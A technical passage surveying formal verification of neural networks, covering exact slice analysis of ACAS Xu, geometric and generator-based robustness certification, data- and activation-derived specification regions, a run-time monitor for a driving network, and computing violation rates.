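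On ACAS Xu, ExactLine found behaviour that sampling had missed. In one head-on encounter, the researchers varied only the distance to the intruder. Within a range where every sample gave "weak left", ExactLine found a band where the network advises "strong left". Repeating the analysis on many lines showed an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can cause the network to advise a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

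The method can also test theories about networks. A well-known explanation is that small changes can fool an image classifier because the classifier behaves almost linearly around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from images to altered versions that fool the network, and found that these lines crossed many pieces, usually more than lines in random directions did. Networks trained to resist such changes had up to five times fewer pieces along comparable lines.

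### SyReNN: exact results on a plane

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extended the method to flat, two-dimensional regions. The tool starts with a polygon and stores its corners in order. Wherever a ReLU's sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool cuts the polygon along the line where the sum is zero. It continues layer by layer until the network is linear on every polygon. The number of polygons grows exponentially in the worst case, but this did not happen in the experiments. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried regions with more dimensions, but tracking all the faces and edges took too much computation.

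They describe three uses:

- **Explaining a classification.** A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributed to a result by adding up the network's gradients along a line from a blank image to the real one. Software had always approximated this sum from samples. Within one linear piece the gradient is constant, so the exact sum is easy to compute. The 2019 study found that the usual approximation was off by 24% to 45% on average. For 100 lines, SyReNN took 20.8 seconds on a small image network, 183.3 on a medium one and 615.5 on a large one.
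- **Drawing decision boundaries.** The researchers fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds in ACAS Xu and let its position vary. For eight such slices, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons, in 10 to 13 seconds each. DeepPoly, a verifier that uses bound propagation, took 8 to 10 seconds with a grid of 625 cells, but could not determine the advisory in most of the interesting area. With 10,000 cells it took more than two minutes and still gave only approximate boundaries.
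- **Repairing a network.** For networks with a suitable structure, correcting the output at the corners of every polygon corrects it on the whole slice. The researchers used this to remove isolated pockets of strong turns from an ACAS Xu network, to remove a band of "weak left" behind the aircraft, and to make the advice more symmetrical. Computing the polygons took about 10 seconds.

### What a slice leaves out

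Apart from rounding errors, these results cover every point on the slice, but they guarantee nothing about points outside it. A plane has no volume in a five-dimensional space, just as a line has no area on a sheet of paper, so even a million verified planes would cover 0% of the ACAS Xu input space. A repair likewise guarantees the new behaviour only on the slice, and the changed weights may also affect the advice elsewhere.

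A user can sometimes extend a proof on a slice to nearby points. If the winning score leads by at least m everywhere on the slice, and the lead can change by at most L per unit of distance, the classification also holds at every point closer to the slice than m/L. Neither ExactLine nor SyReNN calculates L, and for large networks the provable bounds on L are often so high that this distance is very small.

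Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that slices still justify more confidence than samples do. Whether they are right depends on the shape of the region where the network fails. Suppose a network has five inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and fails in a box 0.1 wide in every dimension. A random test hits the box once in 100,000 tries, and a plane that varies two inputs and fixes the other three at random hits it once in 1,000. Random testing finds this failure faster, because an ordinary computer can run so small a network 100,000 times in about a second, while 1,000 planes take about three hours at 11 seconds each.

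If the failure is still 0.1 wide in the three fixed inputs but only a millionth wide in the two that vary, the chance that a random test hits it falls to one in 10¹⁵, while the chance for a plane is still one in 1,000. Slices are therefore useful for finding thin bands, such as the "strong left" advisory in the head-on encounter. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest searching for counterexamples with ExactLine before running a slower, complete verifier.

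An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so a random plane through image space would almost never hit a small failure of either kind. Slices through this space are useful only if their directions correspond to meaningful changes in the image.

### Rotation, scaling and brightness

Some meaningful changes follow straight lines. Adding the same amount to every pixel makes an image brighter, and multiplying every pixel by the same factor changes its contrast. Together the two changes span a plane, so the exact methods apply directly as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white.

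Rotation is more difficult. To fill a pixel of the rotated image, software turns the pixel's position back by the angle, to a point between four pixels of the original, and blends their values. As the angle changes, each pixel's value therefore rises and falls differently. Although the angle is the only parameter, the images follow a curve through the 784 dimensions, and a verifier needs a simpler region that contains the whole curve.

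The easiest choice is a box that gives each pixel its lowest and highest value over all the angles. It contains a huge number of images that no rotation could produce, and a network may fail on those. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a tighter region. Their system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It finds the lower line in three steps, shown here for one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles φ from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees):

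1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at a few random angles and finds the line that runs as close as possible below these values. With five angles, the line is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. Between the sampled angles, the line may lie above the true value. DeepG limits this error by calculating how fast the pixel can change, and splits the range of angles until the limit is tight enough. Here the error is at most 0.10, including a safety margin.
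3. It lowers the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the true value at every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way. DeepG then passes the lines for all pixels to a verifier, in this case DeepPoly. A successful proof covers all of the angles, but the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds for every real rotation, because the region still contains some images that no rotation produces.

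Balunović and colleagues took 100 test images for each experiment, discarded those the network already misclassified, and compared DeepG with boxes. They also tried 100 random transformations of each image to look for failures. The table shows the share of images with a failure or a proof.

| Images and permitted changes | Failure found | Proved with boxes | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
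| MNIST: shift of up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST: rotation ±5°, scaling ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±1°, scaling ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, the failures and proofs together account for nearly all the images. Combined changes are harder. In the third row, where the region has four parameters instead of one, 66% of the images remain undecided.

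DeepG's main drawback was that it was slow. Semantify-NN, another tool for such changes, instead bounds each step of the transformation, such as a sine or maximum, so that an existing verifier can process it. The errors from these steps add up. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) left Semantify-NN out of their comparison in *Certified geometric robustness* because earlier work had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than a verifier called FGV.

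Yang, Laurel and colleagues introduced FGV in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022). It uses simple boxes, but over ranges of angles so tiny that the boxes stay small. It ran 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier verifiers, which was fast enough to use during training. They also applied it to a network for autonomous driving. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) addressed larger classifiers and compared popular ImageNet models under combined rotation, shifting and scaling.

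### Super-DeepG

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA rebuilt DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sampled value. Super-DeepG can therefore try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope with a formula instead of DeepG's linear-programming solver. For the correction, it checks a fixed grid of small intervals all at once.

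On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of the images when the researchers divided the range into one-degree steps. This was every image the network had originally classified correctly. DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, although part of this difference comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. With six-degree steps, both certified only 86%, because larger steps make the proof harder, as larger parts do in branch and bound.

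Larger images are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet photographs, with a network that had no special training for geometric changes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory. FGV does best on networks trained for it, and on one such MNIST network it certified 94.2% of images in 0.002 seconds each. On a CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG study, which was trained for robustness in a different way, FGV never certified more than 23%, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

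The Airbus researchers eventually want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but Super-DeepG so far handles only classification. Its proofs also concern a formula applied to a stored image. The formula doesn't include the new scenery that enters at the edges when a real camera tilts, or any change in light or perspective that comes with it.

### Verification through a generator

No formula describes changes such as rain, a different hairstyle or a runway seen from another position, so researchers use a generator, a network that turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Many generators come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Joining the generator to the network under examination produces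 one larger network with only a few inputs.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, wanted to prove that a face classifier gives the same answer when the head turns. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image as two latent points. Decoding the segment between these points produces pictures of the head at intermediate angles. In pixel space, these pictures lie on a bent chain of line segments. Most verifiers use convex regions, and any convex region that contains both end images also contains their average, an image of two overlapping faces on which a classifier may reasonably fail.

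ExactLine could follow the chain exactly, but a good generator bends it into too many pieces to handle. Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, which later became GenProve, keeps some pieces exact and encloses groups of short neighbouring ones in boxes. Each piece or box carries a weight, the probability that a random point on the original segment ends up there. In a small example, the method proves the property for a box with weight 0.6 but not for the remaining piece with weight 0.4. The property is therefore guaranteed to hold for at least 60% of the segment, whereas sampling would give only an estimate. ApproxLine could process networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

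This approach requires two end images. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) instead start from one image and move it in a latent direction that represents a particular change, such as fog, an artistic style or closing eyes. In an ordinary generator, this may change several things at once, so they adjust the latent space until different changes are independent and each proceeds smoothly. All the changed versions then lie on one latent segment, which makes complete verification feasible. For geometric changes, they report regions about 60% tighter than the best earlier ones. The comparison is not quite even because DeepG's region is guaranteed to contain every image the rotation formula can produce, while the latent segment contains the images that a generator has learned to produce.

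*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) went beyond single images and verified how an aircraft moves over time. The controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using images from a wing camera reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. It is hard to define which 128-pixel images look like a runway, so the researchers trained a generator to produce them from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent variables for other differences, such as which part of a painted dash is visible.

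They divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output for any generated image. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If the heading error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches an area near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edges and point outwards.

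### Generated images and real ones

Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If a real runway has skid marks or wet patches that the generator cannot produce, the controller may fail there even though the proof is correct. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the full range of images a system might encounter, and describes combining a generator with the controller as the state of the art.

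Generators can also produce images that would never occur. Katz, Corso and colleagues noticed odd artefacts when the latent variables were close to −1 or 1, so they verified only the range from −0.8 to 0.8. This is sensible, since a failure on a nonsensical image would be a false alarm, but it means that what the proof covers depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what looks realistic.

One response is to measure how much the generator misses. For each of the 10,000 training images, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verification method to find the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. Recall differed clearly between two generators. One drew only the gaps between the painted dashes and missed much of the centre line. The other, which they used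 for the proofs, came much closer to the training images, and even its worst match showed only a slightly shifted edge line. They also simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, and its paths looked similar with generated and original images.

However, the "true" images in these comparisons came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Recall therefore measures how closely the generator's images match the simulator's. It doesn't measure how closely the simulator's images match those from a real camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

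They also propose combining the generator with pixel noise, which could close part of the gap. If a verifier proved the property for every generated image and for all changes to it up to a distance r, the proof would also cover every real image within r of a generated one for the same position and heading. Recall would then measure the share of a set of real images that the proof covers. But the verifier would again have to handle 128 varying pixels, in addition to the generator's four inputs.

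## Choosing regions from data and from neuron activity

In all the examples so far, a person decided what to check, such as a rule about an intruder, a ball around a photograph or a range of rotation angles. People still write most specifications for neural networks by hand, which *AutoSpec* (2024) describes as laborious and error-prone. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that experts also design specifications for the verification competition. Some researchers have tried to find regions automatically by grouping the training data, looking at which neurons the data activate, or searching outwards from one input until the property fails.

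### Clusters of training data

A ball around a data point may cross a genuine boundary between two classes. Inputs on the far side should get a different label, so a "counterexample" there can be correct behaviour. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, use labelled data to find balls in which a single label should apply. Their method has four steps:

1. DeepSafe groups the data with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters so that each point belongs to the nearest cluster centre. At the start, k is the number of labels. If a cluster contains several labels, DeepSafe splits it again, and continues until every cluster has only one.
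2. It draws a ball around each centre. A ball that reached the farthest point of the cluster might extend into sparsely populated areas near other classes, so DeepSafe uses the average distance r of the cluster's points as the radius.
3. It ranks the clusters by density, which it defines as n/r for a cluster of n points, and sets aside those with low density.
4. For each wrong label l′, a verifier looks for an input x in the ball where score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l), with l as the cluster's label. DeepSafe tries the label with the second-highest score at the centre first, because a counterexample is most likely there and the verifier usually finds counterexamples faster than it completes proofs.

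If the verifier rules out every wrong label, the network gives label l throughout the ball. If it rules out only some of them, the network never gives those labels in the ball, a property Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. This can be enough in practice. For example, a car's developers may need a guarantee that the network never classifies a green traffic light as red or a red one as green, but may tolerate it classifying a green light as yellow.

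Density here is the number of points per unit of radius, not per unit of volume. In five dimensions, doubling both a cluster's radius and its number of points leaves this density unchanged, even though the ball's volume is 32 times as large and the points are much more thinly spread.

### What DeepSafe proved

For one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues started with 2,662,704 labelled inputs, which were generated rather than taken from recorded encounters. Experts supplied important values for each input variable, and the researchers combined these values in every possible way and ran the network to get the labels (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*).

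Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. The researchers ran the verifier Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a 12-hour limit for each.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| All wrong labels ruled out | 18 |
| Some ruled out, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These figures add up to 36, and the study does not say what happened to the other four clusters.

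The network's developers then said that, to matter, a counterexample should have the same heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. The researchers therefore searched the six violated clusters again, using two two-dimensional slices of each in which only the intruder's distance and angle vary. One slice passes through the cluster's centre, and the other uses the cluster's most common combination of heading and speeds. In two clusters, the verifier proved that the slices contain no counterexamples, although counterexamples remain elsewhere in the ball. In the other four, it found counterexamples that the experts accepted as valid but considered borderline and of little importance.

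The 18 verified clusters are about 0.25% of the 7,100, and each proof covers only part of its cluster. The smaller radius leaves out every point farther from the centre than average. The researchers also clustered the points by Euclidean distance (L2), the straight-line distance, but Reluplex cannot handle L2. They therefore checked regions defined by Manhattan distance (L1), the sum of the absolute changes.

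The study states that the L1 distance between two points is never larger than the L2 distance. The reverse is true: from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the L1 distance is 2 and the L2 distance is about 1.41. The study's conclusion still holds, because every point within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r. The region checked is therefore a diamond inside the ball, but in five dimensions it fills only

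(2⁵/5!) / (8π²/15) ≈ 0.05

or about 5% of the ball's volume.

Păsăreanu and colleagues later reported 177 verified regions for ACAS Xu. In 125 of them, the network never gives a wrong label, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong labels. In one region, the network advises "clear of conflict" at every input within L1 distance 0.28 of the centre. If each input is scaled to a range of width 1, this region fills less than 0.05% of the input space. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives DeepSafe's regions for the "weak left" advisory as an example of evidence from formal verification.

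On MNIST, the method produced no verified regions. Gopinath and colleagues clustered 60,000 training images, this time using L1 distance throughout, and checked the ten densest of the 4,524 clusters that had more than one image. Checking nine wrong labels per cluster took 90 queries, 88 of which produced a counterexample. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, and each concerned the label with the lowest score at the centre. They converted the counterexamples into images to check them, and show images of a 1 that the network classifies as 3, 4 or 8.

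Other researchers have changed the shape or size of the regions. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, group neighbouring training points with the same label into boxes. The boxes leave out the boundaries where the advice should change, but also some areas where it should stay the same. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a variant that keeps the cluster's centre but uses the verifier to find the largest radius it can prove.

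### Activation patterns as regions

Balls around training images rarely contain new images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Proofs for balls of that size around every training image would therefore cover almost none of the test images.

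Geng and colleagues define regions by neuron activity instead. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the others free. The region consists of all inputs that put the listed neurons in those states. In the one-input example from the section on splitting, the pattern "ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive" describes the range from 0 to 0.5. A verifier can handle a pattern the same way it handles a branch in neuron splitting.

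Each digit's pattern comes from the training images. The pattern fixes a neuron as active if it is active for at least a fraction δ of that digit's images, and as inactive if it is active for at most a fraction 1 − δ. Lowering δ fixes more neurons and makes the region smaller. The table shows how many test images match the pattern for the digit 1.

| δ | Images of 1 (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
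|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, each fixed neuron agrees with at least 99% of the training images, but an image has to match hundreds of neurons at once, and only 84% of the test images do.

The verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies an input as a 1 whenever it matches the 0.99 pattern, however far the input is from any training image. This is false for δ = 1.0, where Marabou found counterexamples within 0.2 of a training image. The researchers also proved that no input can match the 0.99 patterns of two different digits. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images matched the pattern for their labelled digit, and 24 matched the pattern for a different digit.

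Such a proof connects the states of hidden neurons to the network's output. It does not show that the input is really a 1, and the region may include noise that no person would read as a digit. The proof has a practical advantage over most proofs after neuron splitting because the whole verified region has a single, fixed description. The network computes the neuron states anyway, so a user can check whether a new image lies in the region with almost no extra computation.

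Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST inputs for which the network was known to fail within the competition's radius, and checked only the part of each ball that matches the digit's pattern. With δ = 0.99, all seven proofs succeeded at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. This doesn't make the network more robust, because the counterexamples still exist outside the pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, the proof succeeded for three of seven inputs, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

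### Finding a smaller pattern

A pattern for an MNIST digit may fix more than 700 of a network's 1,024 neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, tried to find out how many of these the proof needs. Freeing a neuron makes the region larger, so it brings in more unseen data but may also bring in a counterexample. Once a pattern includes a counterexample, freeing further neurons cannot remove it. The researchers tested three algorithms:

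- **Coarsen** frees one neuron at a time and runs the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free, and otherwise Coarsen fixes it again. At the end, freeing any further neuron would break the proof. A different order might still lead to a smaller pattern.
- **StochCoarsen** frees a random group of neurons at once. If the proof succeeds, it continues from the smaller pattern, and if not, it tries another group.
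- **OptAdvPrune** uses counterexamples to guess which neurons matter. Suppose a pattern requires (active, active, free, active), and a counterexample produces (active, inactive, active, inactive). The second and fourth neurons differ, so at least one of them has to stay fixed to keep the counterexample out. OptAdvPrune keeps both. It repeats this for many counterexamples and runs the verifier only at the end, or a few times if the first attempt fails.

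For the MNIST digit 1, the results were as follows.

| Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier runs | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

StochCoarsen seems the best compromise here because it achieves most of the gain with less than 4% of Coarsen's verifier runs. On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, Coarsen reduced one pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of test data from 81.4% to 95.4%. The original MNIST pattern covers 70% of the test images, compared with 84% in the 2022 study, although both studies describe the same kind of network and use δ = 0.99. The later study does not explain the difference. Its patterns may also not be quite minimal, because a neuron stays fixed whenever the verifier needs more than five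 minutes.

The researchers estimate that Coarsen made the region for the digit 1 about a million times larger. In 784 dimensions, widening a box by only 1.8% in every direction has the same effect. The estimate is rough. The researchers start from one training image, measure how far each pixel can change on its own before the pattern breaks, and multiply the results, but the corners of the resulting box may lie outside the region.

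Areas are easier to interpret on a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu. An earlier version of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to cover the area where the network advises "weak left" in a head-on encounter. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of the area, and a neuron activity pattern shared by the three points covered 10.6%. A pattern from the whole area covered 26.4%, or 32.4% after the researchers removed the constraints on unnecessary neurons. In the published version, these last two figures are 21.4% and 54.4%.

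Verification is still too slow for large networks. The researchers used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns for 8,192 neurons of VGG-19, an image classifier, but could not prove anything about these patterns. They tested them instead by generating, for each selected image, 100 altered versions that fooled the network. None of these matched the estimated patterns, which is encouraging but does not prove that no counterexample exists.

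### Bounds from training and a monitor on the road

An activation pattern records only whether a neuron is active. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used the neurons' actual values to verify part of a driving network. The network, developed by Audi, takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for the car to follow. One property was that the network should never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

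Because nobody can define "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, the researchers trained a second, small network to recognise right bends from the values of neurons near the driving network's output. The verifier then looked for neuron values at which the small network detects a right bend and the driving network steers far left. It had to analyse only the last layers, not the millions of pixels and neurons before them.

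The verifier still needed limits on the neuron values. Limits that cover every possible image are sound, but they also allow inputs that no camera would record, such as images without texture. Cheng and colleagues instead used the range of values each neuron took in training. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the proof that its values would always stay in that range. These ranges alone were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons.

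The proof holds only while the assumption does, so a run-time monitor has to check, for each new image, whether any neuron value or difference is outside its recorded limits. If one is, the proof does not apply to that image, and the car needs some other safeguard. An out-of-range value may also mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions its developers designed it for.

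With this method, the researchers proved that the driving network never steers far left when the small network reports a right bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead in those cases, and they suspect the driving network itself is the reason.

The small network can also make mistakes. Let γ be the share of all images in which there is a right bend and the small network misses it. The proof does not cover those images, and Cheng and colleagues say that the guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ. When right bends are rare, this figure can overstate how many of them the proof covers. Suppose 5% of images show a right bend and the small network misses a fifth of those. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof covers only 80% of right bends. The monitor cannot reveal these misses, because the neuron values in a missed image may be normal.

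### LEVIS: searching for a large verified region

The methods above propose a region and then check it with a verifier. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the counterexample nearest to a given input c. If x* is the nearest one, every input closer to c satisfies the property, so the distance from c to x* is the radius of the largest ball around c with no counterexample inside.

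LEVIS can calculate this distance exactly with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. For larger networks, a faster solver first treats the problem as continuous, then uses whole-number variables only for the ReLUs whose state is still unclear. It took 1.34 seconds instead of 10.48 on MNIST, and 5.96 instead of 17.47 on CIFAR-10.

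The faster solver finds the true minimum only if the ReLUs it fixed in the first step have the same states at that minimum. Otherwise, it may miss a closer counterexample and report a ball that is too large. The reported error was small (0.004 for MNIST and 0.0009 for CIFAR-10), but a user who needs a proof should still run a sound verifier on the ball.

The best ball around a particular input may be small because the input happens to lie near an edge. LEVIS has two ways to move on from there:

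- **LEVIS-α** looks for counterexamples in several pairs of opposite directions, moves the centre to their average, and repeats this until the radius settles. On a network with three inputs that predicts power flows in an electricity grid, this made the radius three to nine times larger than in two simpler methods.
- **LEVIS-β** collects many balls. It places each new centre just inside the surface of the previous ball, where the property is known to hold, and continues outwards.

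Chehade and colleagues prove that the final ball of LEVIS-α touches the edge of the region at two or more points. The ball still may not be the largest possible, because a ball stuck in a narrow corridor between two wide areas also touches both sides.

For the ball's shape, the researchers prefer cubes because they leave smaller gaps when they overlap. They also say that cubes had the largest volume for the power network, but the radii in their comparison (16.24 for the cube and 47.28 for the diamond) imply that the diamond has about four times the cube's volume.

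On MNIST, most of the balls that LEVIS-β found had radii below 0.07, so even a very large collection would cover almost none of the image cube. The study does not measure what share of the safe inputs the collected balls contain. The balls are more useful for showing how far the property extends around an input and in which directions it fails first.

### Missing cases and wrong labels

Gopinath and colleagues point out that a cluster can lead to a wrong conclusion in two ways. Its label may be wrong for part of the ball, in which case the verifier may report correct behaviour as a counterexample. More seriously, the cluster and the network may be wrong in the same way. Suppose the training data contain many encounters where "strong left" is correct, but none with slow intruders, for which "strong right" would be correct. A cluster of these encounters may extend to slow intruders, and the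 network may have learned from the same data to advise "strong left" for them too. The verifier then proves that the network always advises "strong left" in the region, and the region counts as safe.

In the ACAS Xu experiment, the labels came from the network itself. If the network mislabelled a whole group of neighbouring grid points, they could form a cluster with the wrong label, and a valid proof could then confirm that label. Păsăreanu and colleagues say the labels were verified but do not describe how. Irfan and colleagues avoid this problem by taking labels from the original lookup table, which was computed independently of the network.

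Rare cases are also the least likely to get a region. DeepSafe starts with the densest clusters, and on MNIST it left out 3,029 clusters with a single image, or 40% of the total. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that isolated inputs may show where more training data are needed. Activation patterns have a similar bias, because they include a neuron's state only if it is common among the training images. The test images come from the same collection, so even 98.6% coverage does not show how many digits from a different scanner would match.

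Cheng and colleagues took their driving data from one section of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. The monitor should catch some unfamiliar scenes but may miss others. When the researchers tried to train a small network to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance, probably because the driving network had discarded that information before its last layers. If the driving network also discards the signs of an unfamiliar obstacle, the neuron values may stay within their usual limits and the monitor will give no warning.

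## Measuring how much of a region is verified

When a verifier reports that a region violates a property, it has shown only that at least one input there fails. The failing inputs may fill most of the region or a tiny part of it, so someone choosing between two networks that both fail cannot tell which fails on more of the region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore propose computing the violation rate, the share of the region on which the property fails.

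The ACAS Xu networks show that a verdict of "violated" can cover very different violation rates. Property φ2 covers encounters with a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. It requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advisory. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) lists exact rates for three networks that violate φ2, ranging from 0.15% to 2.20%. The rate gives every violation the same weight, though, and the researchers who first checked φ2 considered its violations acceptable.

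### Limits on the violation rate

The one-input function from the section on splitting shows how a verifier can narrow down the rate:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

Let x range from 0 to 1, and let the property be f(x) > 0.3. The property fails for x up to 0.2, so the true violation rate is 0.2. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and halves every range it cannot decide.

| Range of x | Limits on f | Result |
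|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.1 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.35 | undecided |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.6 | verified |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 | verified |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.85 | verified |
| 0 to 0.125 | 0.1 to 0.225 | violated throughout |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.225 to 0.35 | undecided |

At this point the verifier has verified 0.75 of the region and shown that the property fails on 0.125 of it. The other 0.125 is undecided, so the violation rate is between 0.125 and 0.25. Each further round halves the undecided part, so ten more would reduce it to about 0.0001, but it never reaches zero.

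The same reasoning works for any region and any way of measuring its parts:

P(verified) ≤ P(property holds) ≤ 1 − P(violated throughout)

The difference between the two limits is the undecided share of the region. The limits are certain if the verifier is sound, the parts overlap at most along their edges, and the property fails at every input in the parts counted as violated. VERAPAK's "unsafe" label does not guarantee the last condition.

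### Which inputs count, and how much

P can stand for volume, which treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, or for probability under another input distribution. The choice can change the result a lot. The table applies three distributions to the nine results above. The density 2x makes large values of x more likely, and 2(1 − x) makes small values more likely.

| Density | Verified | Violated | Undecided | Limits on the rate | True rate |
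|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 2x | 0.938 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.016 to 0.063 | 0.04 |
| 2(1 − x) | 0.563 | 0.234 | 0.203 | 0.234 to 0.438 | 0.36 |

The network and the proofs are the same in every row, but the true rate in the last row is nine times that in the second. A violation rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the distribution.

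For images, measurements under the uniform distribution mostly reflect how a network handles noise. *VeriFlow* (2026) proposes training a model of the data distribution so that a verifier can restrict its search to inputs that might occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) handles distributions that are only partly known by using probability boxes, which give lower and upper limits on a cumulative distribution. If we knew only that the distribution of x lay between the two non-uniform ones in the table, the nine results would put the violation rate between 0.016 and 0.438.

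### Exact counting

Marzari and colleagues call the task of finding the exact number of violations #DNN-Verification. Their algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the box adds nothing to the count. If no input satisfies it, every input in the box counts as a violation. If the box contains both kinds of input, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half.

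Marzari and colleagues treat the inputs as points on a fine grid so that they can count them. In their example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 10,201 possible inputs. The property fails for 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. The grid also ensures that the halving ends, because a box eventually contains a single point. Using a grid can change the measured rate slightly. In the one-input example, a grid with steps of 0.01 has 21 violations among 101 points, which gives a rate of 20.8% instead of 20%.

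Counting violations is harder than finding one. The counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are, form a class called #P. Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. They use the same translation from 3-SAT as the original proof for ReLU networks, and argue that each satisfying assignment of the 3-SAT formula corresponds to exactly one violation. This correspondence requires every input to be 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange had to repair the step in the original proof that enforces this restriction.

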